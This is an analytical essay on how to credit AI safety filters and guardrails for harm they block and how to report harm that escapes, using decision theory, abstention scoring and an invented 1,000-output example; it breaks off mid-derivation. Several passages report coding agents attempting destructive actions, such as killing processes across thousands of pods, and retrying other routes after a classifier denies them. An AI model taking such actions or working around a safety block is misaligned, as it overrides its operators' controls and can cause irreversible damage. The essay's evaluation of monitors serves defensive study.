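# Crediting safety filters for the harm they block, and reporting the harm that escapes

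## What a safety filter decides and what has to be counted

A safety filter sits between an AI system and the world and decides what gets through. A chatbot's filter inspects text, while an agent's filter also inspects actions, such as running commands, sending mail or moving money. An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools. Engineers also call a safety filter a guardrail, guard model or safety classifier. The filter is normally separate from the model, so an operator can switch it off without changing the model.

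*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a filter as a function that takes a model's output and returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. Some of the filters it compares use a second language model to judge the output. The others compute a risk score and reject any output that scores above a threshold. An operator who lowers that threshold withholds more outputs and will usually stop more harm, but the filter gets no better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. A filter's worth is usually measured by the harm it averts compared with releasing everything, and that figure alone doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from telling outputs apart and how much from withholding a lot of them.

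### Where filters sit

A filter can act on the prompt before the model responds, on the answer as it streams or once it is finished, or, with an agent, on each proposed tool call before it runs. Many toolkits can filter at more than one of these points. The overview in *guardscope* (2026) includes NeMo Guardrails, which offers input moderation, output moderation and execution checks, and LlamaFirewall, which combines a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), a check that the agent is keeping to its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

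Where a filter sits determines what can be counted afterwards. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a small experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, on 720 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. In one set-up, the filter, Jev, blocked every prompt to which it gave a harmfulness probability of 0.5 or more. In another, it blocked prompts only at 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 straight to the model. For scores in between, the model wrote a response and Jev reviewed that instead. Each prompt was answered, refused by the model, blocked at input, or blocked at output. The filter gets no credit for the model's own refusals, which would have happened without it. A grader can read a response that was blocked at output, but a prompt blocked at input has no response to grade, and the model might have refused it anyway.

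Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two filters on a coding agent. A probe scans what the agent reads, such as files and web pages, and adds a warning when the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, but it doesn't block the content. A classifier judges the agent's actions before they run, but it doesn't check edits inside the project folder or any file reads. A count of the actions it judged therefore leaves out some of what the agent did.

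*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates pre-action denial, which prevents an action, from post-action denial, which lets the action run and withholds only its result. If an agent deletes a database and the filter then hides the confirmation message, the deletion has still happened, so it counts as harm the filter released.

### Release, block, hold, abstain

A filter policy is a rule that determines which of four things happens to each output or action. Releasing an output or action means letting it reach its recipient. Its consequences then follow, and somebody can in principle observe them.

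A block is a final decision not to release a particular output, but it often doesn't end the task. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude, a classifier can decline a request before any output or partway through an answer, and the developer can have another model answer instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a setting that lets the user choose whether the conversation switches models in this way or pauses. Agents complicate the count further. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. The system stops and turns to a person only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that attempts the same deletion twice therefore produces two blocks, although there was only one deletion to prevent.

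Some blocks are wrongful, meaning they withhold an output that would have done no harm. For example, when a writer for Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a downgrade to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

A filter holds an output by delaying it until a person or a second system decides, and the output may still be released. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that a safe/unsafe label for agent actions combines two questions, whether an action is harmful in itself and whether it suits this user's situation. Its filter therefore chooses between execute, ask and refuse, with "ask" covering acceptable actions whose purpose or target remains unclear. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses allow, warn, block and review, but an action with a warning still runs, so "warn" is a release. According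 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may get the chance to review the action before it continues, so the pause is a hold. Through the programming interface, the task stops without that chance for review, so the same event is a block.

A safety filter abstains when it declines to decide. *FinVerify* (2026) describes a gate for financial agents that accepts a claim only when every required check passes and rejects it only when a check proves a violation. If a required check cannot finish, and no other check has proved a violation, the gate abstains. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey on language models, uses the word differently, defining abstention as a model's refusal to answer a query. That refusal already determines what the user gets, but when a filter abstains, what happens to the output depends on a default that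 somebody chose beforehand.

Filters differ greatly in what they do when a check fails. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter against data leaks from coding agents blocks after a timeout, an unreadable reply or a network error, because exposed data cannot be recalled and a false alarm merely inconveniences a developer. In the LlamaFirewall set-up in *MAS-Guard* (2026), scanner errors instead "fail open", so the filter releases what it was checking. Yang sends every internal failure to review. For systems with several checkers, *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends following the strictest verdict and treating a checker's silence as a vote for caution. People also need a default, and OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was a false alarm.

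Recording only that the filter was undecided leaves out whether the output was released. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* keeps undecided cases in a separate "unevaluated" state, since counting them as compliant inflates a reliability estimate and counting them as violations deflates it. That is sensible for estimating reliability but not quite enough for counting harm, because under a fail-open default the undecided output was released and may have hurt someone.

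### What nobody sees after an output is withheld

Criminal justice researchers met the same gap in bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether the defendant comes back for trial. If the judge detains the defendant, it never learns. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) puts this "selective labels problem" into one line, in which D is the decision and Y the outcome:

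Yᵢ = 0 or 1 if Dᵢ = 1 (released); Yᵢ = not observed otherwise.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that, without further assumptions, we cannot identify what detained people would have done if released. More data of the same kind does not help, because each new detention adds another missing outcome.

Filters are somewhat easier to evaluate than judges, because the text of a blocked answer or command often survives and a grader can examine it. But the grader assesses the output, and the harm would have depended on what happened next. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists, among the incidents prevented, an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. These actions would very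 plausibly have caused a large loss, but that is still an estimate, because some other control might have caught the commands, or saved copies might have restored part of the work.

As evidence that the filter is effective, the same post reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial. This evidence is weak because a filter that denied something at random in one session out of ten would produce the same number. Anthropic's controlled test is much more informative. The experimenters planted one command in each of 1,053 sessions, and the filter blocked 937 of them. Every planted command was clearly dangerous, so nobody had to guess which ones should be blocked. The test still measures only how often the filter recognizes a dangerous command, and not how much harm results, because none of the commands could run.

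Logs from a system that has never aborted contain no record of the loss after an abort, as *agent-risk* (2026) points out. Someone has to declare that value, and the logs cannot be used to check it. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) makes the obvious choice and defines the loss as zero when an agent executes no actions. That is reasonable if the only concern is harm that the agent does. However, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) raises the possibility that withholding a warning or a remedy could itself be a source of danger. The paper does not claim that any particular filter has caused such harm, but an account of a filter still needs to allow for it.

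### The quantities in symbols

Suppose a system produces n outputs. Let hᵢ be the loss that output i causes if it reaches its recipient, which is zero for a harmless output, and let vᵢ be the value of output i if it is harmless, with zero for a harmful one. For a filter policy F, let rᵢ(F) be 1 if the output reaches its recipient, at once or after a hold, and 0 if it does not. The loss under F is then

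L(F) = Σ rᵢ(F) hᵢ.

The comparison policy is release-all, written R here, which lets every output through with the same model behind it. Its loss is the sum of all the hᵢ. Averted loss is the difference:

A(F) = L(R) − L(F) = Σ (1 − rᵢ(F)) hᵢ.

Withholding cost is the value of the harmless outputs that never arrived, plus a term K(F) for review, delay and any harm that the absence of an answer causes:

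C(F) = Σ (1 − rᵢ(F)) vᵢ + K(F).

Net averted loss is N(F) = A(F) − C(F). Escaped harm, E(F), is the harm from whatever the policy lets through. For single outputs, this equals L(F), so averted loss and escaped harm add up to the release-all loss, A(F) + E(F) = L(R).

The accounting needs two changes for agents. First, an agent can do damage in its third step and be stopped by the filter at its fifth, so escaped harm has to include damage done before the stop. Yu and colleagues count such harm in the same way in their ledger, whatever happens later. Second, the sum on the right of the formula for A(F) assumes that the filter leaves later outputs unchanged, which is false if an agent is denied and tries another route. The definition L(R) − L(F) still holds, but the two losses then have to come from separate sets of runs.

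A release-all baseline overstates a filter's benefit if its users would not have released everything. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of an overeager agent, the full classifier let through 17% of the dangerous actions. The company calls that a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no permission checks, but arguably a regression for those who had carefully approved each action by hand. Release-all does have the advantage of meaning the same thing for every filter on a given model, and it doesn't credit the filter for the model's own good behaviour.

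### A running example

In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. Releasing a harmful output counts as a loss of 10 units, and releasing a harmless one counts as a gain of 1 unit. The example assumes knowledge that no operator has, namely what every withheld output would have done. Filter A withholds 100 outputs and Filter B withholds 600. The table compares them with three policies that never examine the outputs: release-all, block-all, and one that withholds a random half, for which the table gives the average result.

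| Policy | Harmful withheld | Harmless withheld | Harmful released | Harmless released | Averted loss (units) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release-all | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 |
| Filter A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 890 | 400 |
| Filter B | 48 | 552 | 2 | 398 | 480 |
| Random half | 25 | 475 | 25 | 475 | 250 |
| Block-all | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Filter B averts 80 more units of harm than Filter A by withholding 8 more harmful outputs, but it also withholds 492 more harmless ones, which the last column doesn't count. A filter can also get credit in that column without being able to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Withholding a random fraction q of the outputs averts, on average, the same fraction q of the 500 units at stake.

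Operators sometimes choose something close to block-all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable one, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model for everyone. A later update cut those diversions by about 85% in the company's testing. If the new classifier stops nothing that the old one missed, it cannot avert more loss than the old one did, so averted loss alone would not show the update as an improvement.

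The table shows the same problem more clearly. The policy that never delivers an answer ranks best of the five by averted loss, and a policy that withholds outputs by coin toss scores half as high.

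## How theory says a withheld output should be scored

Block-all scored highest by averted loss in the running example, and it would do so for any set of outputs. Averted loss is the sum of hᵢ over all withheld outputs, and no hᵢ is negative, so withholding another output never lowers the total.

If a score counts every withheld output as a success, a model can improve it by withholding outputs at random. Some question-answering researchers report a hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that this rate has the same flaw, because it treats an abstention like a correct answer.

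A score could instead require a filter to block every harmful output and pass every harmless one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that, for a model able to produce any string, such a filter exists only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. If no algorithm can, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem puts no lower bound on the average error, so a filter may still work well in ordinary use. But for many policies that define harm by an output's meaning or effect, someone has to choose how much harmless output to lose in exchange for protection, and a useful score has to reflect that choice.

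### Charging for harmless outputs

The obvious fix is to subtract the withholding cost from the harm blocked. If we ignore review and delay for now, Filter A nets 400 − 60 = 340 units and Filter B nets 480 − 552 = −72. Block-all nets 500 − 950 = −450, the worst of the five policies. On these numbers, an operator would do better with no filter than with Filter B.

The same prices determine when a single output is worth withholding. Suppose the output has probability p of being harmful. Withholding it averts an expected loss of ph and gives up an expected gain of (1 − p)v, so withholding pays when

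ph > (1 − p)v, which is the same as p > v / (v + h).

With h = 10 and v = 1, the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Of the 600 outputs that Filter B withholds, 48 (8%) are harmful, which is slightly too few for the harm blocked to outweigh the value lost by withholding the harmless ones. For Filter A, the share is 40%. Filter B's 8% is an average, so some of the outputs may well have been worth withholding, and an operator who raised its threshold might get a positive result.

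Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the optimal rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it in general form. Each rejection incurs a fixed loss ε, and the system should reject an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds ε. This differs slightly from the break-even rule above because Chow's model penalizes every rejection, including those that prevent an error. If an operator subtracted 1 unit for every withheld output, harmful or not, the break-even probability would be 1/10 instead of 1/11. The gap is wider when the penalty for harm is smaller. At h = 2, the two rules give 1/2 and 1/3.

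Franc and colleagues concede that the penalty for a rejection is hard to set, especially when errors and rejections are measured in different units. Two other formulations don't require one. An operator can cap the average loss on released outputs and release as many as possible, or fix the release rate and minimize the average loss on released outputs. Franc and colleagues prove that all three problems have the same kind of solution, which is to release outputs whose expected loss is below a threshold and withhold those above it, choosing at random at the threshold if necessary. An operator who doesn't set a penalty therefore still implies one. For example, withholding everything with more than a 1% chance of harm makes sense for an operator who thinks a harmful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block.

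These proofs assume that the system knows the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. A filter whose scores run too high on medical questions and too low on code would presumably need a separate threshold for each topic.

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whom to biopsy. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way of scoring such decisions in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start from the threshold probability pₜ, the risk at which a patient would just opt for treatment, and read from it how the patient weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of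 prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The score is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ),

where TP counts the sick people treated, FP counts the healthy people treated, and n counts everyone. For a filter, TP is the number of harmful outputs withheld and FP is the number of wrongful blocks. "Treat none" corresponds to release-all and scores zero, and "treat all" corresponds to block-all.

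At pₜ = 1/11 the last factor is 1/10, so Filter A's net benefit is 0.040 − 0.006 = 0.034 and Filter B's is 0.048 − 0.0552 = −0.0072. Multiplying by 1,000 outputs and 10 units gives 340 and −72 again, so net averted loss is net benefit in different units. Filter A is worth as much as a filter that stopped 34 harmful outputs per thousand and never blocked a harmless one.

### Varying the price of harm

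The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that a harmful release is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block. Nobody can observe that ratio, and reasonable people will disagree about it. We can instead leave the ratio, h, unspecified and find which policy scores highest at each value. Filter A nets 40h − 60, Filter B nets 48h − 552, block-all nets 50h − 950 and release-all nets zero.

| Loss from one harmful release (h) | Best policy | Break-even probability of harm |
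|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Release-all | Above 40% |
| 1.5 to 61.5 | Filter A | 40% down to 1.6% |
| 61.5 to 199 | Filter B | 1.6% down to 0.5% |
| Above 199 | Block-all | Below 0.5% |

Filter B stops 8 more harmful outputs than Filter A but wrongly blocks 492 more harmless ones, so it scores better than Filter A only when h is above 61.5. Filter B releases 398 harmless outputs and 2 harmful ones, so block-all scores better than Filter B only when h is above 199. Withholding a random half is never the best choice, because its score is always midway between those of release-all and block-all.

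With the sweep, people can often agree on a filter without agreeing on h. Those who put h at 5 and those who put it at 50 should both choose Filter A. Vickers and colleagues (2008) use their curve the same way for a model that predicts biopsy results, built on data from 740 men, 192 of whom had cancer. The model beats biopsying everyone once the threshold reaches about 10%, and it beats biopsying no one up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues suggest that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%, so the model is the better choice without anyone having to settle on an exact threshold.

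Someone still has to choose the range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* interprets its results only for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30, a range chosen in advance. Those thresholds weight a missed cancer between about 2.3 and 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also adds up net benefit over a range into a single figure, and uses thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50 for its curves. In the running example, that range covers only values of h from 1 to 19, so Filter B would never come out ahead. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse would fairly object that the choice of range had decided the comparison in advance.

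The sweep also treats all harmful outputs as equally bad. If one of the 50 would do a hundred times as much damage as any other, whether a filter stops that one could matter more than everything in the table.

### Subtracting what random withholding would avert

Another repair credits a filter only with the harm it averts beyond what withholding the same share of outputs at random would avert, without setting a penalty for wrongful blocks. Filter A withholds 10% of outputs. Withholding a random 10% would avert 50 of the 500 units of harm on average, so Filter A is credited with 400 − 50 = 350. Filter B withholds 60% and is credited with 480 − 300 = 180. A perfect filter would withhold exactly the 50 harmful outputs and be credited with 500 − 25 = 475. Filter A therefore earns about 74% of the maximum credit and Filter B about 38%.

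| Policy | Averted loss | Net averted loss | Averted loss above random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release-all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter A | 400 | 340 | 350 |
| Filter B | 480 | −72 | 180 |
| Random half | 250 | −225 | 0 |
| Block-all | 500 | −450 | 0 |

Policies that don't depend on the outputs now score zero, as they should. This matters because a system can get the overall rate right and still choose the wrong cases. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to decide, before answering a maths question, whether to attempt it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Attempting every question would have been right 81.8% of the time.

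The random comparison includes an implicit penalty for wrongful blocks. Each additional output that a filter withholds raises the random benchmark by half a unit (500 units spread over 1,000 outputs). Withholding a harmful output therefore adds 9.5 to the score and a wrongful block subtracts 0.5, a ratio of 19 to 1. Release-all and block-all tie in the sweep at the same ratio. The ratio depends on how common harm is among the outputs, not on a judgment of how bad a wrongful block is. Filter B gets a respectable 180 because the comparison subtracts half a unit for each wrongful block, while the example sets the penalty at a full unit. The comparison is a good test of whether a filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, but a filter can pass it and still not be worth running.

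### What an abstention is worth

Researchers who study when language models should decline to answer have also debated how to score a withheld output. Every question ends in a correct answer, an error or an abstention, and any single score over all the questions has to place the abstention somewhere between the other two. Zhang and colleagues show that the common scores do this implicitly. Overall accuracy treats an abstention as an error, the hallucination rate treats it as a correct answer, and accuracy minus hallucination rate puts it halfway between them. Accuracy on the answered questions alone leaves abstentions out, so it doesn't show how many questions went unanswered.

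They compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) but also lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). Neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, since the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same release rate, which removes the need to weigh withheld answers against errors. They compared TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, with a separate confidence score used to withhold doubtful answers from the model without that training. TruthRL made fewer errors on average, but it was no better at choosing what to withhold when the confidence score was a good one. With either method, about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong.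 TruthRL's remaining lead came from answering more questions correctly. A separate filter doesn't change the model's answers, so any comparison of a filter with a retrained model has to measure the choice of what to withhold separately from the accuracy of the model's answers.

Filters A and B withhold very different numbers of outputs, so comparing them at the same rate requires an adjustment. One option is to have Filter A withhold additional outputs at random until it also reaches 600. It would then stop 45.6 harmful outputs on average, against 48 for Filter B, so Filter B is slightly better at that rate. We can't compare them at 100 withheld outputs, because the example doesn't specify which 100 outputs Filter B would rank as most dangerous. Matching the rates also doesn't determine which release rate to choose. That choice still depends on how much weight we give to withholding an output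 relative to releasing a harmful one.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, put the price in the open. A user declares a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t, and an abstention earns nothing, so answering pays only if the chance of being correct exceeds t. At t = 0.85, for example, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85. With C correct answers, E errors and N questions, the score is

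U = ((1 − t)C − tE) / N.

A model that always abstains has C = 0 and E = 0, so it scores zero. Its error rate among answered questions is undefined because it answers none. A model that answers some questions gets a positive score only if the fraction of its answers that are correct exceeds t.

Terven and colleagues trained a selector to decide which of a model's answers to show, and compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of questions and the filter 20.2%, with error rates among those answers of 14.5% and 23.0%. Because the selector was better on both measures, it is preferable there whatever the penalty for wrong answers. On a second set, NQ-Open, the selector again beat the filter but scored below zero. Comparing only those two methods would have suggested progress, even though staying silent was better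 than either.

To use this formula for a safety filter, we have to count harmless releases as C and harmful releases as E, so even a correct answer about how to build a weapon counts as E. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues for scoring refusals on safety grounds separately from admissions of ignorance, because mixing the two kinds of abstention would confound a measure of capability.

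Setting t = 10/11 reproduces the weights used in the running example. In the example's units and summed over all outputs, Filter A scores 790, release-all 450, Filter B 378 and block-all 0. Each score is 450 higher than the same policy's net averted loss, so the ranking is unchanged. The zero point has moved from release-all to block-all, which makes Filter B's score positive instead of negative. Filter B is better than blocking everything but worse than using no filter, so whether it "helps" depends on which of those we compare it with.

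### Withheld instead of what?

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) takes the idea from philosophy that harm is a comparison and turns it into a formula. An action harms someone to the extent that they would have been better off under a default action, which the analyst has to choose. The default might be a placebo for a drug, or standard practice for a negligent medical decision.

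Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but by their definition the first harms no one and the second harms one patient in ten, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. They prove that the difference in expected value between an action and its default equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so a net figure alone cannot distinguish the two treatments.

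Net averted loss has the same limitation. Filter A's 340 is 400 units of benefit minus 60 units of harm to people who were denied a harmless answer, and a filter that averted 340 and blocked nothing harmless would have the same net. Richens and colleagues suggest giving harm extra weight. Filter A stays ahead of release-all until that weight reaches about 6.7. But their definition is for a single user, and the person who loses an answer to a filter is often not the person who would have been hurt. Some operators will therefore want to see the benefit and the harm separately.

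The default also matters when an operator replaces one filter with another. If Filter A is already running, switching to Filter B averts 80 more units of harm but loses 492 elsewhere, for a net loss of 412. An evaluation against release-all would show 480 units averted but not this net loss.

For agents the default is harder to define, because "don't do it" can mean several things. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to insure each action an agent takes. The charge for an action is the risk of carrying it out minus the risk of a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval. Chen states that this charge has a definite value only after somebody has fixed the default, what the agent does afterwards, how to measure risk, which actions to group together, and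 which models of the environment to allow. The contract has to set the default in advance, because an operator who could pick it after seeing the charge would pick whichever one made the charge smallest. A filter's default has to be set in advance too, because its supplier would have the opposite incentive and would look for the default that made the filter seem most useful.

Chen's scheme also sets the charge to zero for any action that reduces risk, so such actions earn no credit. This convention is reasonable for an insurer but would be a poor one for judging filters, because some outputs prevent harm. If a filter blocks a warning about a drug interaction, someone may take both drugs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* adds that people may need the withheld information to notice that the policy itself is defective.

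A few such outputs can change the result. Suppose that five of the 950 harmless outputs are warnings, and that withholding one allows as much harm as releasing one of the 50 harmful outputs. Suppose Filter B withholds warnings as often as other harmless outputs, about 58% of the time. Block-all then stops 2 more harmful outputs than Filter B but withholds 2.1 more warnings on average. Block-all was the best policy in the sweep at prices above 199, but once the warnings are counted, it is worse than Filter B at any price.

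### When the harm is extreme

People who favour heavy blocking can rightly reply that if a single release could help someone cause a pandemic, then h is enormous, the break-even probability is tiny, and an operator should withhold almost everything in that area. The same result appears in medicine. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a hypothetical study of prostate biopsy in which biopsying everyone beats using the prediction model when the threshold is below 2% or 3%. They think such a low threshold would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for skin biopsy, which is much safer.

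So the case for heavy blocking depends on losing little when an output is withheld, as well as on the harm being severe. Anthropic's block on biology queries in Fable 5 lost less than an outright refusal would have, because a weaker model still answered them. If a fallback answer keeps 80% of the value of a harmless output, every threshold in the sweep falls to a fifth, and block-all becomes the best policy from about 40 units instead of 199.

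The problem with this reply is that an operator who may raise h after seeing the results can justify any amount of blocking. Leaving aside warnings and remedies, blocking everything outscores any filter that misses some harmful outputs once h is high enough. This happens when h exceeds the number of harmless outputs the filter releases for each harmful one it releases, which is 89 for Filter A and 199 for Filter B. Chen notes that penalizing an agent's risky actions can make it simply refuse when it has no safer substitute.

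An operator who relies on this argument should therefore declare the price before the evaluation, along with the default and the kinds of harm that the price covers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends also stating exactly what the restriction assures, estimating the losses it causes, including harm from what it excludes, and naming the people with the information and authority to challenge or suspend it. It also recommends writing the requirement as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary, instead of a promise that some output will never appear.

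Declaring how much worse a harmful release is than a wrongful block gives outsiders a specific figure to dispute. Choosing block-all over Filter B, with no fallback model, implies that one harmful release is at least 199 times as bad as one wrongful block. That choice needs review whenever a better filter becomes available. If the new filter let through 1 harmful output and 800 harmless ones, still choosing block-all would imply a figure of at least 800.

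## How to define the rate at which harm escapes

After deciding how much weight to give harm and choosing a filter, an operator still has to report how much harm gets past it. In the running example, 10 harmful outputs get past Filter A and 2 get past Filter B. The miss rate divides this count by all harmful outputs, the released-harm rate divides it by all released outputs, and the overall escape rate divides it by all outputs the filter handled.

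| Policy | Miss rate | Released-harm rate | Overall escape rate | Release rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Release-all | 50/50 = 100% | 50/1,000 = 5% | 50/1,000 = 5% | 100% |
| Filter A | 10/50 = 20% | 10/900 = 1.11% | 10/1,000 = 1.0% | 90% |
| Filter B | 2/50 = 4% | 2/400 = 0.5% | 2/1,000 = 0.2% | 40% |
| Random half | 25/50 = 50% | 25/500 = 5% | 25/1,000 = 2.5% | 50% |
| Block-all | 0/50 = 0% | 0/0, undefined | 0/1,000 = 0% | 0% |

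Filter A's supplier could truthfully say that about 1% of the outputs the filter releases are harmful, while a critic could point out that the filter misses one harmful output in five.

### What each rate measures

The miss rate is the chance that a harmful output gets through. It matters most to someone worried about attackers, because an attacker's requests are nearly all harmful and the harmless traffic around them is irrelevant. If all harmful outputs are equally bad, the miss rate is also the share of the release-all loss that the filter fails to avert. It therefore has the same flaw as averted loss, which is that block-all gets a perfect score, in this case 0%. It is also hard to measure, because its denominator includes the harmful outputs that the filter withheld.

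The released-harm rate is the chance that a released output is harmful, which is what someone who has just received an answer would want to know. The literature on abstention calls this selective risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure and suggests that a doctor could use it to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. An operator can estimate the rate by checking a sample of released outputs, without guessing about the blocked ones. Random withholding leaves the rate at 5%, the same as release-all, so a filter can't lower it just by withholding more.

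However, the released-harm rate depends heavily on how much harmless traffic there is. Suppose users also send 9,000 greetings and Filter A releases all the replies. Its released-harm rate drops from 1.11% to about 0.10%, although it still releases the same 10 harmful outputs and its miss rate stays at 20%. The rate is also undefined for block-all, which releases nothing, and a report that printed it as 0% would make block-all look like the safest filter.

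The overall escape rate is useful for planning. An operator who expects a million outputs a month can expect 10,000 harmful releases with Filter A or 2,000 with Filter B. The escape rate equals the miss rate times the share of all outputs that are harmful (the prevalence). It can therefore fall because the filter improved, because users asked for fewer harmful things, or because the filter withheld more of everything.

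A policy that withholds outputs at random would have to withhold 80% of them to match Filter A's 1.0%, and 96% to match Filter B's 0.2%. Yu and colleagues, who designed the G-CARB gate for stopping agents, prove a version of this. If a gate's scores look the same on harmful and harmless runs, and a fraction p of runs would end in harm, the gate can reduce that fraction to α only by preventing at least 1 − α/p of the harmless actions too.

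Filter B does better on all three rates, even though Filter A has the higher net averted loss at the example's prices. None of the rates includes a penalty for withholding harmless outputs. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors in language models, recommends reading the error rate among answers together with the share of requests answered. Another option is to report the yield, the share of all outputs that are both harmless and released. The yield is 89% for Filter A and 39.8% for Filter B.

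### How the rates are connected

Suppose a filter handles n outputs, of which a fraction π are harmful. Let R be its recall, the share of harmful outputs that it withholds, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Let b be the share of all outputs that it withholds. The filter then releases n(1 − b) outputs, and nπ(1 − R) of them are harmful. Dividing the second number by the first gives

released-harm rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b).

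The rate is 1.11% for Filter A (0.05 × 0.20 / 0.90) and 0.5% for Filter B (0.05 × 0.04 / 0.40), as in the table. A policy that withholds at random has R = b on average, so the last two factors cancel and the rate equals the prevalence.

A filter therefore lowers the released-harm rate only if it withholds a larger share of the harmful outputs than of outputs in general. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, found a checker that didn't. They ran it on 900 answers that human annotators had compared with the source documents. The annotators found unsupported statements in 302 of the answers. The smallest version of the checker withheld about 1.2% of all answers but only one of the 302 unsupported ones (0.3%), so 33.9% of the answers it released were unsupported, compared with 33.6% for publishing everything. The rates for the two larger versions,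 34.0% and 33.8%, were also higher than for publishing everything.

A much simpler prompt, which only asked the largest model whether every factual statement had support, released 41 of the 302 and brought the rate down to 9.3%. It also withheld a third of the sound answers. An unsupported statement is often harmless, so these figures aren't rates of harm, but a rate of harm would be calculated the same way.

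The same study shows why released-harm rates from different populations are hard to compare. On question answering, the simple prompt missed 16.0% of the unsupported answers, and 4.8% of the answers it released were unsupported. On texts written from structured data, it missed only 10.3% of the unsupported texts, but 26.0% of the texts it released were unsupported. The released-harm rate was higher in the second task because about 62% of the texts had an unsupported statement, compared with about 17% of the answers in the first.

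Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the identity for a system that sends a language model's most doubtful answers to a reviewer, and draw two practical conclusions. First, once the prevalence and the share withheld are fixed, recall determines the released-harm rate, so a supplier who reports an improvement in both is reporting the same improvement twice. Second, the same gain in recall lowers the released-harm rate more where harm is more common. For a filter that withholds 5% of outputs, raising recall by 10 percentage points lowers the released-harm rate by about 0.5 points if the prevalence is 5%, and by about 3.2 points if it is 30%.

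They also show what is wrong with a popular summary of filter quality, the AUROC. This is the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful output a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. They prove that

average recall over all values of b from 0 to 1 = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC.

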